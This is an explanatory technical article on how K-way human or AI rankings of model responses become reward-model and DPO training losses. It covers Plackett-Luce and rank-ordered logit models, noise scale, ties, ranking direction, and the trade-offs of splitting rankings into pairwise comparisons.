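# Rank-ordered logit, best-worst questions and the noise in K-way rankings used for RLHF

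## How do people's rankings of model responses become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a reward learned from people's preferences. People read several responses to the same prompt and judge which are better. Engineers then fit a second network, the reward model, to those judgments. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, and training raises that number for the responses people preferred. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

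RLHF uses a second network, the reward model, for two reasons. First, nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can tell a good answer from a bad one, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes is far easier than writing a good one. Second, reinforcement learning needs more scores than people can supply. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, the reinforcement learning step used 256,000 prompt-and-response episodes, and each one needed a score. Forty contractors could not have supplied those on demand, so the reward model scored the responses instead. As a result, the language model is trained on the reward model's approximation of the contractors' judgments, including its mistakes.

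### What the contractors did

The InstructGPT task is the standard example of a K-way ranking, which orders K responses to the same prompt from best to worst. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test, and showed them 4 to 9 responses per prompt. A labeler first gave each response an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or contained violent content. After assessing each response individually, the labeler ranked them all. The instructions encouraged ties where responses seemed about equally good, but the researchers dropped the ties before training.

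Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers for rankings in order to collect comparisons faster. A labeler who ranks four responses without ties provides 6 pairwise comparisons, and one who ranks nine provides 36, after reading the prompt only once. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs and trained on those, which has its own drawbacks. The training set held about 33,000 prompts, roughly four fifths of them from users of OpenAI's API and the rest written by the labelers.

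The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. A separate group who had produced none of the training data agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time. Reward models trained on data from some of the labelers predicted those labelers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the other labelers' choices with 69.6%, about as well as one labeler predicted another. These figures are averages, so 72.6% agreement could come from judgments that are all moderately reliable or from a mixture of near-certain judgments and near-guesses.

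In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues showed labelers four responses and asked only for the best one. They used four rather than two to spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. They had tried asking for absolute scores, but people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. About 5,000 choices were enough to teach a model to continue a story in a given style. For summarizing text, they used 60,000.

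Picking the best of four responses gives the order of only three of the six pairs, and even that choice was hard. On two of the tasks, the researchers agreed with each other on the best response about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired labelers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on the other. These percentages are not directly comparable with InstructGPT's, since four options leave more room to disagree than two. Ziegler and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the lack of ground truth, especially when responses were similar, as they often were because the same model had written them.

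The four-way task has fallen out of use, and so, to a large extent, has the assumption that a person does the ranking. In the November 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert describes a mix of human and AI feedback. Companies still pay people for preference data, at a dollar or more per judgment and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. A language model acting as a judge costs less than a cent, so many teams start there. Others use a reward model trained by someone else, or have an AI judge score responses against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI data is low-noise and high-bias. The mathematics below is the same whether a person or a model does the ranking.

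### From choices to numbers

A ranking contains no numbers except positions, and the reward model has to produce a number. The bridge is the random utility model, which economists use to infer what people value from what they choose. Train (2012), in *Logit*, sets it out for a person facing several alternatives. The utility of each alternative is a systematic part, which the researcher can model, plus an unknown part, which the researcher treats as random:

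$$U_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i$$

In RLHF, the alternatives are responses and the systematic part $r_i$ is the reward. The random error $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else that influenced the labeler at that moment, such as a misread sentence or a personal dislike of bullet points. The labeler prefers the response with the higher total utility, $r_i + \varepsilon_i$, and so usually, but not always, prefers the one with the higher reward.

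To get probabilities out of this, one has to say how the errors are distributed. If they are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve, also known as the extreme value distribution), the probability that response $i$ comes out best in a set takes a simple form:

$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

Economists call this rule the logit model, and machine learning researchers call it softmax. Ziegler and colleagues used it to train their reward model, adjusting the network to make the labelers' picks as probable as possible.

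The formula came before its justification by random errors. As Train recounts, the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from an axiom about choice, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which the odds between two items do not depend on what else is available. Dividing the probability of $i$ by the probability of $k$ confirms this, because the sum in the denominator cancels and leaves $e^{r_i - r_k}$, which involves no third response. The psychologist A. A. J. Marley later showed that Gumbel errors lead to the formula, and in 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden proved the converse, that the formula requires Gumbel errors. IIA is a strong assumption about people, and the usual model for whole rankings depends heavily on it.

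With only two responses, softmax becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The expression on the right is the logistic function of the reward difference, written $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. A wins whenever B's error exceeds A's by less than $r_A - r_B$, and the difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual approach in RLHF as assuming a random utility model with Gumbel noise and fitting the rewards by maximum likelihood.

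If a prompt asks why the sky is blue, and response A has a reward of 1.5 while response B has 0.5, the difference is 1. Since $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, the model predicts that 73 labelers in 100 will prefer A. Training works backwards from labelers' choices to rewards. If 73 labelers in 100 do prefer A, a reward difference of almost exactly 1 makes their choices most probable. For a single judgment, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice, which is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, calls training a reward model "logistic regression on reward differences".

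Only the difference between two rewards affects the predicted preference. Rewards of 11.5 and 10.5 give the same 73% probability as any other pair one point apart, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs until responses written by their labelers averaged zero. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, describes a related limit. If a dataset compares poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code, the data don't determine the gap between a poem's reward and a program's reward.

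### Scale, or how much noise there is

The zero point is harmless. The unit of measurement causes more trouble. The example above fixed the amount of noise in advance by giving the errors a standard Gumbel distribution. Let the size of the errors vary instead, by multiplying each of them by a number $q$. The Bradley-Terry probability becomes

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{q}\right)$$

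Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the model this way for AI preference data and conclude that choices reveal only the ratio of the reward gap to the noise. In the sky example, where the two responses are one point apart, doubling the noise lowers the probability that a labeler prefers A from 73% to $\sigma(0.5)$, about 62%. Halving the reward gap while keeping the original noise gives the same probability. So no number of further choices between A and B can distinguish a labeler with a large reward gap and a lot of noise from one with a small gap and little noise.

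Economists usually multiply the systematic utility by a factor called the scale instead of dividing it by $q$. The scale is $1/q$ in the notation above, so a lower scale means noisier choices. Bierlaire's *Choice with multiple alternatives* shows that as the scale approaches zero, all options become equally likely regardless of their utilities, and as it grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. Since the data cannot separate the scale from the utilities, economists by convention set it to 1 and estimate everything else in those units. Bierlaire warns that the scale still exists even though it no longer appears in the formulas.

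Setting the scale to 1 is harmless if every judgment in the dataset is equally noisy, because the rewards then share a unit and have the right order and relative spacing. It causes errors when the noise differs between judgments. Suppose two groups of labelers agree entirely about the merits of responses A and B, but one group is hurried and its judgments have twice the noise of the careful group's. Fitted separately, the careful group's choices give a reward gap of 1 and the hurried group's give 0.5. Someone comparing these estimates might wrongly conclude that the hurried labelers care less about whatever makes A better. If equal numbers of choices from each group are fitted together with one scale, the labelers prefer A about 68% of the time and the estimated gap is 0.74, because the noisier judgments pull it toward zero.

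If every gap between rewards shrank by the same factor, it would matter little, because the responses would keep their order and one could rescale the rewards afterwards. But if the hurried judgments are mostly of bad responses and the careful ones mostly of good responses, the gaps among the bad responses shrink more than those among the good ones, and the reward model underestimates how much bad responses differ.

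No dataset reveals the scale itself, but it can reveal the *ratio* of two scales if the same rewards lie behind both sets of judgments. In the example, if we assume that the two groups value the responses alike, the figures of 1 and 0.5 imply that the hurried group's scale is half the careful group's. The conclusion depends on this assumption, because a real difference in how the groups value the responses would produce the same figures.

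### Easy and hard judgments in one ranking

A K-way ranking raises this problem even when one labeler ranks responses to one prompt. Someone ranking seven responses may immediately see which is best and which is gibberish, but then have to order four or five middling ones that say roughly the same thing. The finished ranking doesn't show which of these judgments were easy and which were hard.

When two responses are close in reward, the Bradley-Terry model predicts a preference probability close to 50%, and a larger gap makes the predicted preference more reliable. But with a single fixed scale, the model can't account for a judgment that is noisier than its reward gap implies. For example, a labeler might compare the top two responses carefully and then, tired or bored, order the rest by glancing at their length. Even if the fifth and sixth responses were as far apart in reward as the first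 and second, the labeler would put them in the wrong order more often. Training on both judgments with the same loss assumes that they are equally reliable for the same reward gap.

Economists and marketing researchers used the same model and met the same difficulty when they asked survey respondents to rank products or policies. For RLHF, the questions are whether the lower part of a ranking is noisier than the top in this sense and, if so, how a loss that learns from the whole ranking should account for the extra noise.

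## What is the rank-ordered logit, and why is it the Plackett-Luce model?

The rank-ordered logit is a probability model for a whole ranking. It takes the softmax rule for picking the best response and applies it repeatedly: to all K responses, then to the K − 1 that remain once the winner is out, and so on until only one is left. If $r_{(k)}$ is the reward of the response in place $k$, the probability of the ranking is

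$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_{(j)}}}$$

Each factor is one stage. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have rewards of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, so that their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 1. Then

$$P(ABCD) = \frac{7.39}{12.76} \times \frac{2.72}{5.37} \times \frac{1.65}{2.65} = 0.579 \times 0.506 \times 0.622 \approx 0.183$$

Four responses can be ranked in 24 orders. ABCD is the most likely order, but under the model fewer than one labeler in five would produce it.

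Statisticians call this the Plackett-Luce model and usually write it without exponentials. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling rankings in R*, give each item a positive "worth" $\alpha_i$ and set its probability of being chosen equal to its share of the total worth of the items still available. Setting $\alpha_i = e^{r_i}$ turns their formula into the one above. In the plain Plackett-Luce model, an athlete or a product has one fixed worth, whereas economists let utility depend on measured attributes of the item and the person. A reward model is closer to the economists' version because its rewards depend on the text.

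### From random utilities to a product

The formula follows from the random utility model if the errors are independent Gumbel draws and the labeler lists the responses in order of total utility. An example with three responses shows why the probability of a whole order is a product of separate choice probabilities.

B has a higher utility than C in exactly two situations: either B is the best of the three, or the order is A, B, C. So

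$$P(ABC) = P(B \text{ beats } C) - P(B \text{ is best of the three})$$

This identity, which Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, uses in his proofs, holds for any distribution of errors. Now substitute the softmax probabilities, writing $v_i$ for $e^{r_i}$:

$$\frac{v_B}{v_B + v_C} - \frac{v_B}{v_A + v_B + v_C} = \frac{v_A}{v_A + v_B + v_C} \times \frac{v_B}{v_B + v_C}$$

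The right-hand side is the probability of choosing A from all three, times the probability of choosing B from the remaining two. The equality holds because B and C have the same $v$ in the pair as in the triple, as IIA (the independence of irrelevant alternatives) requires. Conversely, Yellott notes that if choices and rankings come from the same random utilities, rankings split into independent choices only when the choices obey IIA.

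Without IIA, knowing which alternative came first changes the odds for second place. If A won, neither B nor C had a utility above A's, and this rules out more of B's high utility draws than C's when B has the higher average utility. *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* (Yan and Yoo, 2014) gives an example with three alternatives and normally distributed errors, in which the second alternative beats the third in 72.9% of all rankings but in only 70.4% of those where the first alternative is ranked top. With Gumbel errors, the two percentages would be equal.

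Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, considered errors that are independent and identically distributed across items. He found that several distributions besides the Gumbel reproduce the Bradley-Terry model exactly for pairs. Once people also choose among three items, the Gumbel is the only well-behaved distribution that gives choices satisfying IIA. A good fit of the Bradley-Terry model to pairwise data is therefore weaker evidence for the rank-ordered logit than it may seem, because other ranking models can give the same pairwise probabilities.

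IIA is least believable when some of the options are near-copies. If responses A and B have rewards of 2 and 1, labelers pick A 73% of the time. Adding a third response that repeats B with one comma moved lowers A's share to 58% under the softmax rule, but a labeler who regards the two copies as the same answer would presumably still pick A 73% of the time. If *every* response gets one copy, the combined share of the two As stays at 73%, as it should. Yellott illustrates this property with a tray of coffee, tea and milk, where offering several identical cups of each shouldn't change how often people take coffee. He proved that this milder requirement, combined with independent random utilities, implies Gumbel errors and hence IIA.

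Allison and Christakis (1994), in *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, defend IIA as a reasonable approximation. They argue that it is no less plausible for rankings than for single choices, where researchers routinely accept it, and that rankings make violations easier to detect. A count of parameters supports the last point. With four responses, three reward differences can match any set of first-choice probabilities, so first choices from one fixed set can never contradict the model. With rankings, the same three differences must account for 24 probabilities, so a ranking model can fit poorly on data that a first-choice model would fit perfectly.

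### The labeler need not start at the top

The product gives the probability of a ranking that follows one set of utilities with Gumbel errors, however the labeler produced it. The labeler could repeatedly pick the best remaining response, throw out the worst response first, or sort the responses into good and bad piles and then order each pile. The product can be read as a description of the first procedure, but Allison and Christakis stress that this is "only a behavioral interpretation". Their derivation assumes that each item has a utility and that the final order follows those utilities.

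The formula also fits a labeler who ranks from the top down, making a new judgment with new errors at each stage. Yan and Yoo distinguish a ranking constructed this way from one that reveals a single set of utilities. Under the standard model both accounts give identical probabilities, so rankings alone aren't enough to tell which is right. The accounts are no longer equivalent if the noise changes from stage to stage, because a single set of errors cannot be small for the first choice and large for the third.

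### Several discoveries of one model

The model has so many names because people in different fields arrived at it. Luce's 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior* supplied the axiom, and in 1975 the statistician Robin Plackett derived the ranking formula in *The analysis of permutations*. Working separately in marketing, Punj and Staelin used the model in 1978 to study how students choose graduate business schools. Chapman and Staelin developed it further in 1982 and noticed that the estimates changed with the number of ranks used. In 1981 the economists Beggs, Cardell and Hausman generalized McFadden's logit model to rankings of cars because they wanted to forecast demand for electric cars.

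Marketing researchers call the model the "exploded logit" because, in Yan and Yoo's account, one ranking explodes into several pseudo-observations, each a choice from a smaller set than the last. The ranking ABCD becomes a choice of A from all four, of B from B, C and D, and of C from C and D. Economists call it the "rank-ordered logit". Allison and Christakis, who brought the model to sociology, preferred "exploded" because the economists' name is easy to confuse with models for ratings on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5.

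Allison and Christakis also found that the model already existed in medical statistics. The Cox proportional hazards model, from 1972, describes how long patients survive. A patient's hazard, the rate of dying at a given moment among those still alive, is a baseline rate common to everyone times $e^{f}$, where $f$ depends on the patient's characteristics. When someone dies, the baseline cancels, so the probability that it was patient $i$ is $e^{f_i}$ divided by the sum of $e^{f_j}$ over everyone alive just before. Multiplying these fractions over all the deaths gives what Cox called the partial likelihood, which is the rank-ordered logit with the order of deaths in place of the ranking.

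If total utility $U_i$ equals $r_i$ plus a Gumbel error, then $e^{-U_i}$ is distributed like a waiting time with a constant hazard of $e^{r_i}$. The response with the highest utility has the shortest wait, so ranking responses by utility is the same as ordering their waiting times from shortest to longest. Because the hazards are constant, after the first wait ends, the rest continue as though they had just begun. Each stage is therefore a new softmax choice among the remaining responses, which extends the three-response argument above to any number of responses.

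The link let researchers in 1994 fit rankings with survival-analysis software they already had, by treating each respondent as a separate group of patients. The rank-ordered logit command in the statistics package Stata, *cmrologit*, still runs a Cox regression internally. The link took longer to become known in machine learning. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, described it as "relatively little known" and did not cite Allison and Christakis. Nagpal also identified a possible problem for AI training: proportional hazards restrict how the utilities of two responses can differ, and a response that divides opinion may break the restriction. If half the labelers love an answer and half hate it, its utilities form two clusters, which no single reward plus a Gumbel error can reproduce. Nagpal supports this with an argument and a diagram rather than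 an experiment, so how much the problem distorts real reward models is an open question.

### Incomplete rankings and ties

Labelers often rank only some of the responses, such as the top two of four. The likelihood then includes only the first two stages, with the unranked responses still in the denominators. For A first and B second, it is $0.579 \times 0.506 \approx 0.293$. The number of stages kept is the ranking depth. At a depth of one, only the first factor remains, and the model is the ordinary softmax choice that OpenAI used in 2019 when it asked labelers for the best of four. Yan and Yoo point out that if the model is correct, any depth gives consistent estimates, meaning that they approach the true values as the data grow. Discarding lower ranks then only makes the estimates less precise.

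A recorded ranking of A, B, C is ambiguous unless we know which items the labeler saw. If the labeler saw D but left it off the list, D ranks below the others and the probability is 0.183, as before. If the labeler never saw D, it drops out of every denominator and the probability is $0.629 \times 0.622 \approx 0.391$. Turner and colleagues call these top-*n* and subset rankings, respectively, and found that most software packages handle only one of them. Someone who confuses the two can fit the wrong likelihood without getting an error message.

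Ties need more thought. Allison and Christakis assume that a labeler who ties two items really prefers one of them, and that the researcher simply doesn't know which. The probability of the tied ranking is then the sum over every way of breaking the tie. If A comes first, B and C tie, and D comes last, this gives

$$P(ABCD) + P(ACBD) = 0.183 + 0.130 \approx 0.313$$

Computation grows quickly with the number of tied items, since five items can be ordered in 120 ways. An approximation from survival analysis needs less computation, but becomes inaccurate when a large share of the remaining items tie.

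A tie can also mean that two items are about equally good. In that case, a tie between B and C is evidence that their rewards are similar, which the sum above doesn't use. Turner and colleagues built their package around an extension of Plackett-Luce that treats a tie as a separate outcome, like a draw in football. That seems closer to what InstructGPT's labelers meant by a tie, so by dropping ties, OpenAI lost some evidence about which responses had similar rewards.

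The tie formula also covers the many surveys that ask people to tick their three favorite items from a list without ordering them. *Estimating Preferences from Coarse Rankings* (Albagli, 2026) shows that Stata's command can analyze these answers if the ticked items are entered as tied for first place and the rest as tied for second. Stata's manual had given such data as an example of what the command cannot analyze. The resulting likelihood is algebraically the same as that of a specialized model from 1999 that few researchers had adopted. A best-worst question on four items can be entered the same way, with the two middle items tied.

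### Ranking from the worst upward

One would expect it to make no difference whether a labeler ranks from best to worst or from worst to best. In the rank-ordered logit it does. To build the ranking from the bottom, reverse the sign of every reward and apply softmax to the choice of the *worst* response. The exponentials for A, B, C and D become 0.135, 0.368, 0.607 and 1, and the labeler removes D, then C, then B:

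$$\frac{1}{2.110} \times \frac{0.607}{1.110} \times \frac{0.368}{0.503} = 0.474 \times 0.547 \times 0.731 \approx 0.189$$

The rewards and the final order are the same as before, but the probability is 0.189 instead of 0.183.

With three items, the two calculations agree on a ranking only if the middle item's reward lies exactly halfway between the other two. They agree on every possible ranking only if this holds for each item in turn, which means all three rewards are equal. This is a version of an impossibility theorem that Block and Marschak published in 1960, building on Luce. Yellott presents it as following from three assumptions that each look harmless: choices and rankings share one set of random utilities, rankings break up into independent choices, and the direction of ranking doesn't matter. Together, they imply that a person is indifferent between all the items.

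Yellott traced the puzzle to the shape of the Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the right, so large positive errors are more common than equally large negative ones. Reversing the signs moves the long tail to the left and produces a different model. Any symmetric distribution, such as the normal, gives a reversible ranking model, but a model with normal errors has no simple product formula and takes far more computation.

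The effect on any one ranking is small. Yellott found by computer search that, for three items, the two models' probabilities for a ranking never differ by more than 0.05, which he thought practically impossible to detect in an experiment. The probabilities of rare upsets change more, proportionally. Under the standard model, D, the weakest of the four responses, comes first in 7.8% of rankings, and A comes last in 2.1%. Under the reversed model, the figures are 3.8% and 6.4%. Large errors are therefore more often a bad response ranked too high under the standard model and a good response ranked too low under the reversed one, but neither pattern is based on studies of labelers.

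Reversing the ranking can also change the estimates. Stata's manual fits the model in both directions to eight rankings of six job applicants by personnel managers. After correcting the sign of the reversed estimates, the weight on good grades falls from 1.98 in the usual direction to 1.21 in the reverse, and the weight on a year's work experience falls from 2.32 to 2.15. Eight rankings are too few to read much into these numbers. The manual describes such differences as usually unimportant and doesn't recommend either direction.

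### The likelihood as a training loss

Taking the negative logarithm of the ranking probability turns it into a loss for a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_{(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,\,y_{(j)})}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{(k)}$ is the response in place $k$. In some papers the sum runs to $K$, which only adds $\log 1 = 0$. For two responses, the loss reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss for the ranking ABCD is $0.546 + 0.680 + 0.474 \approx 1.70$, with one term per stage.

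At each stage, a training step raises the winner's reward by one minus its predicted probability and lowers each loser's reward by that loser's predicted probability. Over the three stages, A's reward rises by a total of 0.42 and B's by 0.28, while C's falls by 0.06 and D's by 0.64 (before multiplying by the learning rate). D's reward changes the most because D loses all three stages. If the labeler had ranked D above C, D's reward would have risen by 0.36 instead. The loss uses the same scale for all three stages.

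The same likelihood can train a language model without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on preference data, without reinforcement learning. DPO defines a response's reward by how much more probable the response is under the model being trained than under a fixed reference model.

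Let $\rho(x,y)$ be the probability of response $y$ under the model in training, divided by its probability under the reference model. The implied reward is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which would be far too expensive to compute. Fortunately it depends only on the prompt. Adding the same amount to every reward multiplies the top and bottom of each softmax fraction by the same factor, so $Z(x)$ cancels at every stage, just as the arbitrary zero point of a reward model does. What remains is the Plackett-Luce form of DPO:

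$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{s_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_{(j)}}}, \qquad s_{(k)} = \beta \log \rho(x,\,y_{(k)})$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, a reward gap of 1 between A and B means that training has raised the probability of A relative to B by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. This is a small change per word when the response is several hundred words long.

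Researchers continue to build on this loss. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) uses it to train on ranked descriptions of videos, and *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) starts from it. *STAIF* (2026), which trains models to follow complex instructions, keeps only the first stage, a ranking depth of one. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) derive a version without the reference model. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) mentions a method that generalizes the approach to ranking models other than Plackett-Luce, including Mallows-type models.

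Rafailov and colleagues put the ranking form in an appendix. For their experiment on writing positive film reviews, they sampled four completions for each of 25,000 openings. An automatic classifier could have ranked each set of four, but they trained on the six pairs from each set instead.

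## What is gained and lost when a ranking is split into pairs?

OpenAI did not train InstructGPT's reward model on the full ranking likelihood. Instead, Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into all the pairs it implies and applied the Bradley-Terry loss to each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{(i)}) - r(x,y_{(j)})\big)$$

Each term of this all-pairs loss compares a response with one that the labeler ranked below it, so a ranking of $K$ responses gives $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ terms. For the ranking ABCD with rewards of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, the six terms add up to 1.90 and average 0.32. Statisticians call this kind of splitting "rank breaking".

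### Keeping a prompt's pairs together

At first the researchers pooled the pairs from all prompts and shuffled them. The reward model then overfitted in a single pass over the data, fitting the training pairs at the expense of predicting new ones. When they instead kept all the pairs from each prompt together as a single item in a training batch, the overfitting stopped and accuracy on held-out comparisons improved.

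Ouyang and colleagues attribute the overfitting to repetition. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs, so if the pairs are shuffled, the network can train on the same text in eight separate updates. Their reward models tended to overfit after one pass through the data anyway, and shuffling amounted to several passes in one. The pairs are also highly correlated. The top response wins all eight of its comparisons, so a network that has memorized that text as a winner can predict the later ones without learning what makes an answer good. If the 36 pairs stay together, the network adjusts its weights once for the whole ranking. This also takes less computation, because the network runs once for each of the nine responses instead of once for each of the 36 pairs.

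This finding concerns the order in which training uses the pairs, and it gives no reason to prefer pairs to the full likelihood, which also uses a whole ranking at once. The full likelihood needs the same nine rewards, and computing the softmax fractions from them takes almost no extra work. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, likewise find no computational gain from splitting when people list their top choices in order. Splitting saves computation when the rankings are less complete. If someone reports only which item came tenth, the exact likelihood has to sum over all 362,880 possible orders of the nine items above it.

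### Why all pairs give the right rewards

The all-pairs loss treats the pairs as independent judgments, although they are not. Six independent judgments about four responses have 64 possible outcomes. Only 24 are rankings, and the other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Multiplying the six pair probabilities for ABCD gives 0.149, but the ranking's probability under Plackett-Luce is 0.183.

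Minimizing the loss still recovers the right rewards if Plackett-Luce holds. Under that model, A finishes above B with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, whatever other responses are in the ranking. Each pair taken alone is therefore a Bradley-Terry observation, and its average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. The true rewards achieve this for every pair at once, so they also minimize the sum. Dependence between the pairs doesn't change this, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are correlated.

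Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, show the same fact in terms of ranks: the all-pairs estimate is the set of rewards at which each item's expected rank equals its average observed rank. A single training step also compares expected and observed results. With the rewards above, A's expected number of wins against the other three responses is 0.73 + 0.82 + 0.88 = 2.43. A beat all three, so the step raises its reward in proportion to the difference, 0.57. D's expected number of wins is 0.77 and it beat none, so its reward falls by 0.77 on the same scale.

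Splitting has two advantages here. The argument used only the pairwise probabilities, so splitting requires weaker assumptions than the full likelihood, which relies on IIA at every stage. If labelers' errors followed one of Yellott's other distributions, which match Bradley-Terry only on pairs, the all-pairs loss would still give the right rewards, but the full likelihood might not. Unlike the rank-ordered logit, the all-pairs loss is also the same whether one reads the ranking from the top or from the bottom.

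### Splits that give the wrong rewards

Keeping only some of the pairs can bias the reward estimates, even if they are the pairs the labeler was presumably surest about, such as the best response against the worst. Suppose A has a reward of 1 while B and C both have 0. In the rankings where A and B are first and last in either order, A is first 83% of the time, although it beats B in only 73% of all rankings. Fitting a loss to best-against-worst pairs would therefore put A's lead at 1.62 instead of 1, and collecting more rankings wouldn't correct the error. The bias arises because the ranking itself determines which pairs are kept. For B to finish first and A last, C also has to land between them, which is less likely than B merely beating A.

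Keeping only neighbors in the ranking (first against second, second against third) has the opposite effect, because neighboring pairs are disproportionately close calls. In the same example, A's lead comes out at 0.74. With three responses, the neighboring pairs and the best-against-worst pair make up all the pairs, and their errors cancel.

Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, worked out exactly which splits are consistent under Plackett-Luce. The pairs must come in complete stages. If a split compares the second-placed response with the third, it must also compare the second with every other lower-ranked response, all with equal weight. Different stages may have different weights, including zero. This follows from IIA, because comparing the winner with every remaining response preserves the odds between any two of them. The all-pairs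 loss satisfies the rule because it includes every stage and weights every pair equally.

Complete rankings are therefore safe to split into all pairs, but incomplete ones may not be. Khetan and Oh warn that using every pair implied by a partial order, with equal weights, generally gives inconsistent estimates. Suppose labelers only sort four responses into a better two and a worse two, and that A has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. Estimating A's lead from the four pairs that match a better response with a worse one gives 1.25, although the true lead is 1.

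This may matter for InstructGPT, whose labelers could tie responses, because dropping a tied pair while keeping the others leaves this kind of partial order. Khetan and Oh's result doesn't carry over directly, since their proof assumes that the shape of the order is fixed in advance, and OpenAI's labelers chose when to tie. I'd guess the error is small if ties were rare, but in this example it exaggerates gaps.

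### How much precision is lost

A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs but much less evidence than 36 separate judgments would. If A is ranked above B and B above C, the pair A and C adds no information. Errors are also shared across pairs, so a labeler who misreads the weakest response and puts it first gets eight pairs wrong at once. Treating the pairs as independent makes the reward estimates look more precise than they are.

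Han and Xu give a formula for the true variance of the all-pairs estimate. When all the responses have equal rewards, it simplifies to

$$\text{true variance} = \frac{K+1}{3} \times \text{variance assuming independent pairs}$$

The factor is 1 for K = 2, 1.67 for K = 4 and 3.33 for K = 9. At K = 9, the true standard error is therefore about 1.8 times the naive one. The six pairs from a ranking of four carry as much information as 3.6 independent pairs, and the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine carry as much as about 10.8.

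The dependence affects the stated uncertainty but leaves the estimates centered on the right values. It also affects how much weight each prompt should get, so it matters for reward models even though engineers rarely compute standard errors for them. InstructGPT's loss divides by the number of pairs, so a ranking of nine counts as much as a ranking of four. By the figures above, it should count three times as much. Adding up the pairs without dividing would make it count six times as much.

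The full likelihood has no such problem, and it gets more information from each ranking. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two methods for RLHF and proves that both converge to the true rewards. It also proves that the full likelihood is asymptotically more efficient, meaning that with enough data its estimates vary less around the truth. In the paper's simulations, which used rankings of four and nine items and between 10 and 500 samples, the full likelihood had the smaller error as the data grew, and the difference was larger for rankings of nine.

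These results assume that labelers follow Plackett-Luce, with the same scale at every stage. They also assume that the reward is a linear function of known, fixed features, as it would be if only the last layer of the network were trained, but OpenAI trained the other layers too. The efficiency result is an instance of a general theorem that maximum likelihood has the lowest asymptotic variance when the model is correct, so we can't use it to judge which loss does better when the model is wrong.

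The full likelihood's advantage is modest. A calculation with equal rewards shows that the all-pairs loss needs about 6% more rankings of four, or 14% more rankings of nine, to match the full likelihood's precision. In Han and Xu's simulations, the standard deviation is also only slightly larger for all pairs. They recommend the all-pairs estimate when one wants to know the uncertainty, because computing the full likelihood's variance requires going through every possible order, which takes 720 times as much work for sets of eight.

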